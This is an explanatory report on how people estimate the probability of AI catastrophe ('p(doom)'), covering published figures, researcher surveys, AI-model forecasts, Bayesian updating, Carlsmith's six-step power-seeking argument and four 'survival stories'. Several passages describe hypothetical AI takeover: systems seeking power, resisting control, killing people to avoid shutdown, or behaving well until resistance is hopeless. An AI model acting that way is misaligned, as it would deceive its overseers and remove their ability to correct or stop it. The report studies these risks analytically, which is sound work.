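# How optimists and pessimists about advanced AI weigh the chance of catastrophe, and whether machine common sense lowers it

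## The two camps and the claim about common sense

Advanced artificial intelligence means AI that matches or surpasses people at most intellectual work. The people who study and build it disagree about what will happen when it arrives. Some expect a boom, with large and lasting gains in science and living standards. Others fear doom, usually meaning a catastrophe in which advanced AI causes humanity to die out or permanently lose control of its own future. Many people give a number for the probability of doom, or p(doom). This is a subjective probability, based on how strongly one person expects the outcome rather than on a measured frequency. The published numbers cover nearly the whole scale. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, founder of the company AMI Labs, is at the other end. He gives no figure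 but thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

### Doomers and boomers

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sacked its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board's reasons were unclear, and reporters turned to a philosophical explanation. The Economist's *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world* described a divide in Silicon Valley between "doomers", who believe that unchecked AI poses an existential risk and want stricter regulation, and "boomers", who play down the risk of apocalypse and stress progress. It counted Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI to start a rival, Anthropic, among the doomers. It described the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen as leading the boomers, with some sympathy from LeCun, then at Meta.

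Gina Helfrich of the University of Edinburgh uses the same two words in an account of the crisis, *Casting new light on the war between AI ‘doomers’ and ‘boomers’*. Helfrich illustrates the doomers' fear with a thought experiment from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which someone tells a very capable machine to make as many paperclips as it can. The machine kills everyone, partly because people might switch it off and partly because their atoms could be used to make more paperclips.

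The labels are convenient but misleading. The Economist's definition of a doomer combines a belief about risk with a preference about law, and a person can hold one without the other. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia and is among the best-known optimists, also thinks AI labs should not ship systems they do not control. Commercial interests complicate the labels further. The Economist noticed that its doomers tended to be early leaders with proprietary models, while its boomers were more often smaller firms that were catching up and liked open-source software. Some people fit neither camp, because they have a low p(doom) but do not share the boomers' views. Helfrich observed that both camps thought artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full range of human intellectual ability) was imminent. Helfrich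 disagreed, and regarded extinction as a distraction from harms that AI was already doing.

The biggest problem is the range of opinion that the word "doomer" covers. A few months before The Economist put Amodei in that camp, he told Fortune (2023) that he guessed things would go really well, with a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that they would not. By September 2025 he was giving a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* reports the rest of the remark, a 75% chance that they go really, really well. So someone classed as a doomer rated a very good outcome three times as likely as a very bad one. The figures leave no room for a middling outcome, though, so it is probably unwise to read them too closely.

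Using one word for both Amodei and Nate Soares hides most of their disagreement. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. According to RNZ's *Could AI end up killing us?* (2025), he considers it a good bet that a child born today is more likely to die from something AI does than to finish high school. He gives no percentage there, but the comparison only works if the chance of such a death within about eighteen years is somewhere near one half or above.

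### September 2026

For years, p(doom) was mainly insiders' shorthand. That changed on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned on X that AI's developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend), agreed. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Another colleague, Samuel Marks, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported all three statements the next morning in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, and conceded that nobody can validate warnings this vague.

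Coxon's post passed 150 million views. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reports that researchers at OpenAI backed the warning, while a senior Pentagon official dismissed it as a "doom loop". Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI standards centre, wrote of a meaningful risk, according to the same article. US lawmakers were calling for new rules within two days, according to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quotes a House Democrat who wanted to act "with urgency".

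Hubinger's number was hardly new. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists it alongside estimates from Elon Musk, who has gone as high as 20%, and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, who puts the chance at 10% to 20%. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) is unsure why this post, rather than an earlier one, drew so much attention. He suggests that the timing may have mattered, since AI agents had recently hacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

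Critics said the companies were hyping their products and pointed out that Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public. Coxon replied that he had left two months before his equity would have vested. That answers the charge reasonably well for him but not for the colleagues who stayed, although VandeHei and Allen say that dozens of people inside the AI companies had sounded increasingly spooked in private conversations over the preceding months.

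Huang objected to the number itself. Asked about Hinton's estimate on a New York Times podcast later that month, he called it "not grounded on science" and said that such predictions do harm, for instance by scaring young people away from college. Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, compares this with Hinton's remark to CNN in August that estimates like his are a "wild guess". So neither man thinks that anybody has calculated the 10%. They disagree about what an uncalculated 10% is good for. Hinton's view, as Constantin reports it, is that it flags a serious risk, since nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. That is true, but the comparison depends on the disputed figure. People board buses every day at some much smaller risk of a crash, and Huang and Hinton are arguing about which of these two risks AI resembles.

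Others doubted the value of p(doom) estimates. Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, advised skepticism about them, and Harford wondered whether swapping p(doom) figures is a good way to begin a serious conversation about preventing catastrophe. By contrast, the mathematician Tim Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, described a newcomer's attempt to think the question through, and mentioned in passing that a 30% chance of extinction within five years is not an extreme position "in some circles".

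One person who does show the working is Scott Alexander, whose blog post, Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, attaches a probability and a short argument to each of some twenty claims. His p(doom) is 20%. Set beside the others, the range looks like this:

| Who | Figure | Of what | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.99% | doom, not further specified | in the press September 2026 | Scribner |
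| Dario Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | September 2025 | Axios |
| Scott Alexander | 20% | AI that people can no longer stop wants to eliminate them | 2026 | Astral Codex Ten |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades | August 2026 | Constantin |
| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | AI kills all humans within the next decade | September 2026 | VandeHei and Allen |
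| Yann LeCun | none | doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | in the press September 2026 | Scribner |

The middle column matters as much as the figures, because even one person's estimate can be reported as the chance of different outcomes. Axios described Hinton's 10% to 20% as the chance of human extinction in one article and of "societal collapse" in another. Surveys and group forecasts provide many more numbers, which are hard to interpret for the same reason.

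### Cups, plates and paperclips

One argument for lowering these numbers starts from intuitive physics (also called common-sense physics or naive physics), the everyday, untaught expectations people have about how objects behave. For example, people expect a cup to still exist when it is hidden behind a cereal box, and to fall when it slides past the edge of a table.

Common sense includes both intuitive physics and an understanding of what people want and how they expect one another to act. For example, when a host asks a guest to clear the table, the guest takes the empty plates and leaves the one somebody is still eating from, though the host mentioned no exceptions.

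A third term, "world model", comes from both engineering and psychology. It means a system's internal representation of its surroundings, which the system uses to predict what will happen next. A driver relies on a world model when he sees a ball roll into the road and brakes in case a child follows.

Some people think common sense in machines makes catastrophe less likely, because a machine capable enough to be dangerous would also know what its instructions meant, and so would not turn everyone into paperclips through a misunderstanding. Others think AI is not dangerous yet because it understands the physical world too poorly.

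The two thoughts, that a system without common sense is harmless and that a system with it is benign, do not easily fit a system with great ability and patchy common sense. Alexander believes that AI is heading that way for now. He writes in Astral Codex Ten that AI systems are becoming more intelligent and useful faster than their "floor for common sense" is rising, by which he means the stupidest mistake they ever make. He expects this to make a visible disaster more likely, since such a system might be clever enough to do something horrible but too foolish to wait until nobody could stop it.

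Gowers usefully sorts arguments on this subject into layers. The bottom layer holds the arguments that occur to people when they first consider the issue, the next holds the usual replies, and the one above that holds the replies to those. The claim about common sense belongs to the bottom layer. This does not count against it, but its worth depends on how well it holds up once the replies are considered.

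### Conditional probability, odds and updating

Three pieces of elementary probability help in saying how much an argument like this is worth.

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another, written P(A | B). For example, a flight might have a 15% chance of leaving late in general, but a 60% chance when it snows. Alexander's estimates are conditional probabilities. He defines a "point of no return", after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. He estimates a 50% chance that the first AIs past that point would want to eliminate humanity if companies pursue safety only as far as normal commercial incentives push them, and a 20% chance if companies make the effort they make now.

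If those first AIs do not eliminate humanity, Alexander sees a further 30% chance that something else, such as a lasting dictatorship, permanently limits human potential. The 30% applies to the remaining 80%, so the chance of either outcome is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44. His probability of "doom" is therefore 20% if the word covers only the elimination of humanity by those AIs, or 44% if it covers both outcomes.

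Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and 25% is odds of 1 to 3. In general, a probability p is odds of p / (1 − p), and odds of o are a probability of o / (1 + o).

Odds are worth the trouble because they make updating easy. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, takes this form:

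new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the claim is that AI will cause human extinction, and a piece of evidence has a 40% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 50% chance if it is false. The ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Someone who initially gives the claim a 10% probability has odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying these by 0.8 gives odds of 0.8 to 9, or about 0.089, which is a probability of about 8%.

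The same evidence would lower a person's estimate from 25% to about 21%, while Yampolskiy's would still round to 99.99%. Lowering his to 10% would take a likelihood ratio of about 1 to 90,000, so no modest piece of evidence will reconcile the two ends of the scale.

None of this answers Huang's complaint, because the starting odds and the likelihood ratio are still judgements. But the rule does show how strong a claim is. Anyone who says an argument moved their estimate from 10% to 1% is claiming a likelihood ratio of 1 to 11, and it is fair to ask them to defend it.

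This report therefore begins by explaining what a stated probability refers to, then covers the steps that make it up and the step at which optimists and pessimists disagree. Next, it states the common-sense argument exactly and tests each premise: that AI systems grasp the physical world as people do, and that understanding leads to safe behaviour. The likelihood ratio comes last because it depends on all the rest.

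## Settling what a stated probability refers to

Two people who both put p(doom) at 10% may agree about very little. One may mean that AI will have killed everybody by 2036, while the other may mean that if somebody builds AGI, people will lose control of their future at some point afterwards. To compare the two numbers, a reader has to know which outcome each person has in mind, by what date and on what assumptions. It also helps to know whether each number is the person's own conclusion or a compromise with other people's views.

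### Outcome, date, condition and whose opinion

The word "catastrophe" covers outcomes of very different sizes. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10% of the world's population but allows an eventual recovery, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. Besides extinction, existential outcomes include a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but cannot decide their own future. A cyberattack that cut off a billion people's electricity for a month would count as catastrophic even if it killed few of them.

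People, including specialists, easily lose these distinctions. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) introduces Wikipedia's list of p(doom) figures as estimates of human extinction, although its footnote quotes Wikipedia's broader definition, "existentially catastrophic outcomes". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) says Amodei put the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 25%, but Axios had reported a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which covers extinction but also many other outcomes.

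A probability is even easier to misread when it covers two outcomes joined by "or". According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), 272 experts saw a one-in-five chance, within five years, of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that could kill millions. AI could meet the first condition without killing anybody, so the estimate's similarity to Hinton's 10% to 20% can be misleading.

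The deadline attached to a probability can also change when it is repeated. Hubinger's figure was for the next decade, which most people would take to end in 2036. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes his words but gives the deadline as 2030 a few lines later. The same date appears in The Irish Times' headline *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), which continues with a question about whether it is worth investing in a pension. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance by September 2036 would mean only about a 4% chance by the end of 2030. A 10% chance by the end of 2030, with the risk continuing at the same rate, would imply about 22% for the decade.

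People tend to drop the conditions when they repeat a probability. Suppose one person thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and, if it arrives, a 20% chance of causing human extinction. If only AGI could cause extinction, this person's probability of extinction from AI built by 2050 is 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%. A second person is sure that AGI will arrive by then but gives it a 10% chance of causing extinction, so their total is also 10%. If a company built AGI tomorrow, the first person's probability would rise to 20%, while the second's would stay at 10%.

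Hinton's figures show why it matters whether a probability reflects only the speaker's own judgment or also other people's. Grey and Segerie list him at 10% to 20%, as the press usually does, but *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists him at 50%. The likeliest explanation is that he still holds both figures, with about 50% based on his own reading of the arguments and 10–20% after allowing for the many well-informed people who are less worried. Similarly, a doctor who thinks a patient has a 50% chance of a rare disease might tell the patient 20% after learning that two equally good colleagues would say 5%.

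The adjusted figure draws on more information, so it is usually the better guide to action. The unadjusted one is more useful for finding out why people disagree, since people who have all moved towards one another will give figures closer together than their own reasoning would produce. Averaging adjusted figures also counts some opinions more than once. Hinton himself does not claim much for either figure. Harford quotes him telling the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

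### The survey of AI researchers

A survey avoids some of these problems because everyone answers a question with known wording. The best-known example comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published in one of six leading AI venues during the previous year. They replied between 5 and 24 October 2023, according to the peer-reviewed version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). The results are therefore three years old and are weak evidence of what researchers think now, but they are still worth knowing, partly because people quote them so often and partly because they show how much the wording matters.

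Nearly every respondent answered two questions about extinction-level outcomes. For one, they were asked to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will eventually exist, and to divide 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The other question had three versions, and each respondent saw one at random.

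| What the question asked about | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run effect (e.g. human extinction), assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

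The median is the middle answer, while a minority of very high answers pulls up the mean. So a newspaper can use the same row of the table to report truthfully that AI researchers put the risk at 5% (the median) or 16% (the mean). Neither figure shows how widely the answers vary. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%.

The answers in the last row were higher than those in the second, which is odd because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment. Its probability cannot be higher than that of the second row, which includes it. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but the gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The same thing happened in 2022, when the means were 15.7%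 and 20.5%. The more specific wording probably brought a vivid scenario to mind.

Whether researchers seemed to become less worried between 2022 and 2023 also depends on the question. The mean probability they gave to an "extremely bad" effect fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%.

The wording had larger effects on forecasts of when AI would arrive. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, but the date they gave for a 50% chance that machines could fully take over every occupation was 2116. The two events sound nearly the same, and Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. They also cite a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million. The lower estimates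 came from people who first saw examples of low-probability events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X".

If AI researchers were that easy to sway, the 5% would be worthless. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, argues that they probably are not. Someone who believes the risk is one in a million and wants to give a whole percentage would write 0 or 1, so it is hard to see why they would write 5. Researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of very capable AI also gave similar or slightly higher numbers than the rest, although they had presumably come across other small risks. This is a decent argument against a millionfold error, but it does little to rule out a threefold one.

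A more common complaint is that worried researchers were more likely to take part, as only 15% of the roughly 20,000 people contacted did so. But committed worriers are unlikely to have produced the result, because the invitation did not mention risk and the median was still 5% among those who had given the subject little or no thought. AI Impacts does concede that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to extinction and how much to disempowerment or something else extremely bad. Some respondents wrote that they had other outcomes in mind. Headlines that give a 5% chance of extinction therefore overstate what the researchers said.

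*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. It adapted one of these questions for the audience of an event at Harvard, and the median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range. Attendees had chosen to come to a discussion of AI risk, and the wording and the date also differed.

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024. In October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon", and it does not appear to have published them since.

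### Forecasts by AI models

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of forecasts by four leading AI models. At the launch these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The institute selects the models by their scores on an index of AI capability and includes no more than one from each model family.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a weekly process in which each of four models chooses its own web searches, reads what it finds and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The headline figure is the median of the four models' probabilities.

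AIRO defines outcomes much more exactly than most people who give a p(doom). Its main question is about a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, with AI as the proximate (immediate) cause. People could still disagree about whether some cases count, such as a terrorist using AI to design a virus. Other questions cover disempowerment and smaller harms above a series of thresholds, such as 100,000 deaths or an equivalent amount of illness or economic damage. The institute sets the equivalent economic damage at $220 billion.

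The table compares the forecasts of 10 September 2026 with those of human experts, who answered similar questions in May and June.

| By | AI-caused, AI models | AI-caused, human experts | Any cause, AI models | Any cause, human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | not given |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

The models estimated a 0.01% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe in the next twelve months. Their estimates for 2050 were further apart, at 1.5% from Opus 5 and 7.5% from GPT-6 Astra. The forecasts also change over time. Harford, writing after the launch, gave the 2050 figure as under 5%, so anyone who quotes AIRO should give the date of the forecast.

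The Forecasting Research Institute also asked for forecasts that depend on how fast AI improves. If the best AI in March 2027 scored at the high end of a model's own forecast, that model's probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. This would raise the headline figure from 0.47% to about 0.67%, which is not a dramatic increase over this period.

It is hard to say how far to trust these forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how quickly this success fades on less traditional ones. A question about the deaths of 800 million people is far from traditional. The four models are also less independent than four people might be. Two come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and their training data presumably included much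 of the human argument about p(doom), so their median may partly summarize what people have already written.

### Ten percent a decade

A probability for one period does not determine the probability for a longer one. For example, a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction in the next ten years is compatible with many different chances over 75 years, roughly the remaining lifetime of a small child.

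One answer assumes that the danger stays constant. If h is the risk in each year, humanity survives ten years with probability (1 − h)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 0.9 gives h ≈ 0.0105, or about 1.05% a year. It is slightly more than 1% because the risk in later years applies only if humanity has survived the earlier ones. Over 75 years the chance of survival is 0.9 multiplied by itself 7.5 times:

1 − 0.9^7.5 ≈ 0.55

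The total is 55%, so extinction within the child's lifetime is more likely than not.

The other answer assumes that the danger lies in a single transition. Perhaps if the first AI systems that could overpower humanity do not do so, they or their makers prevent any later system from trying. If that transition falls within the next ten years, the 75-year total stays near 10%. In an intermediate case, where the risk starts at 10% and halves every decade, the total is about 19%.

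So two people can agree about the next ten years and still give 10% and 55% for the next 75, because they expect different things to happen after the first dangerous systems appear. Alexander's 20%, which applies to the first AIs that people could no longer stop, fits the single transition. A recurring danger, such as a terrorist group getting hold of a capable model, looks more like a constant rate, although the rate may fall if defences improve. Someone thirty years from retirement faces a 27% risk before then at the constant rate and 10% with a single transition, and continuing to pay into a pension would be wise in both cases.

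The AIRO forecasts imply something in between. They work out to roughly 0.1% a year until the end of 2030, 0.3% a year from 2031 to 2050, and 0.14% a year for the rest of the century, so the models' answers put the highest yearly risk in the 2030s and 2040s. These rates are approximate because the institute takes a separate median for each date.

They also allow a fair comparison with Hubinger over the same period. At those rates, AIRO's chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by September 2036 is about 2%. Hubinger's is more than 10%, at least five times the models' figure. The real gap is larger, because his figure is for the death of everybody, while AIRO's includes any catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity.

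### The objection that such numbers mean nothing

Shendruk thinks the inputs to this arithmetic are worthless, and calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Rain forecasts draw on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash draw on a century of flights, but human extinction has no such record. Shendruk quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write that forecasters of this risk "aren’t drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches better than anyone else's. On this view, a famous person's number has only their reputation behind it, and it distracts from harms that AI is already causing, such as a deepfake scam that cost an 86-year-old woman nearly $1 million.

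The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by having them state a measurable outcome and a deadline, then waiting to see who was right. Harford calls waiting "not wholly satisfactory" as a way to test forecasts of extinction.

Ten years without a catastrophe would hardly help us tell which of two forecasters was better. Suppose one puts the chance of catastrophe this decade at 10% and the other at 1%, and in 2036 everybody is still alive. The first had given this outcome a 90% chance and the second 99%. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.99, or about 0.91, where a ratio of 1 would favor neither forecaster.

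As Harford notes, people can observe the smaller losses that AIRO covers, and may learn something from them about the larger ones. If the models overestimate how often AI causes billions of dollars in damage, we should trust their figure for mass death less. But this inference depends on how closely the smaller losses are related to the larger ones. A long run of accurate forecasts about cybercrime would not show that anyone can predict whether AI will try to take control.

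Shendruk also argues that combining baseless numbers produces another baseless number. This is right if the answers contain no information. If they contain a little, averaging can cancel some of the errors, though not the ones that everybody shares. The odd answers in the AI Impacts survey suggest that some errors are shared.

The usual reply is that governments and companies have to act anyway. AI Impacts argues that policy decisions are already bets on guesses about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guess of whoever is in charge. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines how high a probability of doom a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for the faster economic growth that advanced AI might bring, rather than estimating the probability itself.

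A decision can imply a probability. Suppose human extinction would destroy 100 units of value, and a safety rule would halve the risk of extinction but sacrifice 1 unit. If the risk is p, the rule saves 0.5 × p × 100 = 50p units on average, which is more than the 1 unit lost whenever p is above 2%. A government that rejects the rule because the loss is too large is acting as though p were below 2%, even if no minister has ever stated a figure.

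This reply works against anyone who wants to avoid probabilities altogether, but it gives much less support to the published numbers. The decision implies only that p is on one side of a threshold, and the threshold depends on debatable values and on whether the rule would really halve the risk. Needing a probability also doesn't make people good at estimating it. Still, knowing which side of the threshold p is on is sometimes enough. In this example, Hinton and Amodei would both support the rule, so arguing about whether the right figure is 10% or 25% would waste their time, but they would need to argue with someone who thinks it is 0.1%.

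Harford has another objection, which the reply does not answer. He retells a story about planners at a large mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. They did not seriously consider whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles, so even a perfect forecast would not have helped them much. A lawmaker who accepts a 10% chance of extinction has a similar problem. Engineered viruses and AI systems that escape human control call for different laws, and the lawmaker cannot tell from the 10% figure which to worry about.

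## Breaking the probability into steps

Someone who gives a p(doom) of 10% and someone who gives 40% may agree about nearly everything. They can find where they differ by breaking their estimates into steps, which they can't do from the totals alone. The usual method is to list the events that would all have to happen for doom to occur, estimate the probability of each one given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. For example, if a flight has a 30% chance of landing late, and a passenger on a late flight has a 50% chance of missing her connection, the chance that the flight is late and she misses her connection is 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%.

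### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) applies this method to one form of doom, in which people lose control of AI systems that permanently disempower humanity by 2070. These systems would outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They would also make and carry out plans, using world models accurate enough to predict what they would gain from power over people.

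Each probability below assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
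| 4. Some systems in use do seek power, with a large impact (say, over $1 trillion of damage) | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith puts step 5 as low as 40% because he thinks people might well recover from serious failures. If AI systems started stealing money or seizing infrastructure, companies might recall them and governments might ban them, much as nuclear accidents led countries like the US to cut back on nuclear power. But AI might improve too fast for anyone to learn from early failures, and a system with long-term aims might behave well until resistance was hopeless. Carlsmith includes step 6 because disempowerment would be less of a loss if the AI systems went on to create a good future, though he thinks we shouldn't count on that.

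He called the 5% estimate "highly-unstable" and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. Expecting powerful AI sooner cannot explain the whole increase, because even if steps 1 and 2 were certain, the other four would give 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 9.9%. So he must have become more worried about at least one later step, or about some route to disempowerment that the six steps don't cover.

Other people can put their own numbers into the same steps. Comparing the results can show why two estimates differ, which is much more useful than knowing only the totals. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, chose his numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later raised to about 4%. Carlsmith's estimate was 5%. Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that the main difference was his greater optimism about possible remedies.

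Critics can also dispute particular steps. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes steps 3 and 4, on alignment and power-seeking. Both rely on "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek power because it helps with almost any goal. Thorstad accepts that power is useful but points out that agents have several goals at once. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but Thorstad wouldn't necessarily rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. To cause a catastrophe, an AI system would have to want power so badly that it would accept permanently disempowering humanity to get it. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned without wanting power that badly.

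This is a strong objection to anyone who goes straight from "power is useful" to "AI will take over". It weakens Carlsmith's estimate less, because he gives step 3 a probability of only 40%, and step 4 requires only some of the systems to seek power. If Thorstad persuades a reader to halve the probability of one of these steps, the total also halves, to about 2.6%.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask how humanity might survive. They describe four "survival stories" and raise a difficulty for each:

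- Technical barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. But AI may help to improve AI, and millions of systems no cleverer than people could be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and its weapons.
- Humanity bans the research. But every company and country gains by carrying on, so a ban would need the whole world to agree.
- Powerful systems have benign goals, or at least goals that destroying humanity would not serve. But they may compete with us for resources and resist our attempts to control them.
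- Oversight works, so people reliably detect and disable any system that wants to destroy humanity. But human overseers and off switches sometimes fail.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Cappelen and colleagues use "destroyed" to mean extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They do not count a world in which AI governs but leaves people free to run their own lives.

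They work out the result for several imaginary characters. Each percentage is the chance that a story succeeds if the stories to its left have failed.

| Character | Technical barriers | Ban | Benign goals | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
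| Ban fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The moderate optimist gives each of the four stories a 50% chance of failing, so the chance that all four fail is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. The pessimist gives each a 90% chance of failing, which makes the chance 0.9⁴, or 65.6%. Their totals differ by a factor of about ten, even though their figures for each story differ by a factor of less than two.

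In the preprint, a hesitant pessimist gives each story between a 5% and a 25% chance of success. The preprint puts the resulting chance of destruction between roughly 24% and 81%. The lower figure should be 0.75⁴, or about 32%. The 24% presumably comes from multiplying by 0.75 a fifth time.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least 5%. If the first two stories together offer at most an 80% chance of survival, keeping the total risk under 5% requires benign goals and oversight together to save us in at least 75% of the remaining cases. They consider this demanding to believe, but it is less demanding than it sounds, because someone who gives benign goals a 50% chance, and oversight a 50% chance if the goals turn out badly, already reaches 75%.

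The moderate optimist's 6.25% is close to Carlsmith's 5%, but it covers a few thousand years, while Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070. The longer period makes oversight much harder, because a 0.1% chance of failure each year becomes a 63% chance of at least one failure over a thousand years.

In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc praises the four-part scheme but argues that the case against benign goals falls short. Cappelen and colleagues expect AI systems to favor some people over others and so to come into conflict with humans. Svarc replies that nation states do both, and that this alone gives little reason to think they will destroy humanity. We would also want a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons and the psychology of the people who control them. The comparison is awkward, though, because the people who run nation states would die with everyone else.

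Cappelen and colleagues offer a partial answer, that more capable agents tend to use more resources. Svarc responds that as agents become more capable, their goals also tend to become more varied, and might include avoiding violent conflict.

Svarc is more convincing about the evidence. Cappelen and colleagues argue that current training methods don't reliably produce the intended goals, and cite a collection of examples by Shah and others. In one example, a model that should work out the value of an expression first asks the user a needless question. But Shah and others designed many of the examples to show the problem, and warned that they are little evidence of how common it is.

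Svarc claims only that the paper gives no good reason to reject a probability of 90% or more that powerful AI will have benign goals. But if the moderate optimist raised that probability alone from 50% to 90%, the chance of destruction would fall from 6.25% to 1.25%, well below the 5% that Cappelen and colleagues treat as a minimum.

### How multiplication goes wrong

The worst mistake is to treat steps as independent when they tend to fail together. Imagine someone who cannot decide between the strong optimist and the pessimist, and thinks each has a 50% chance of being right. Asked about any one survival story on its own, she would give it a 50% chance, the average of 90% and 10%. If she multiplied four of these answers she would get 6.25%, like the moderate optimist. But her real probability is the average of the two totals:

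0.5 × 0.01% + 0.5 × 65.61% ≈ 33%

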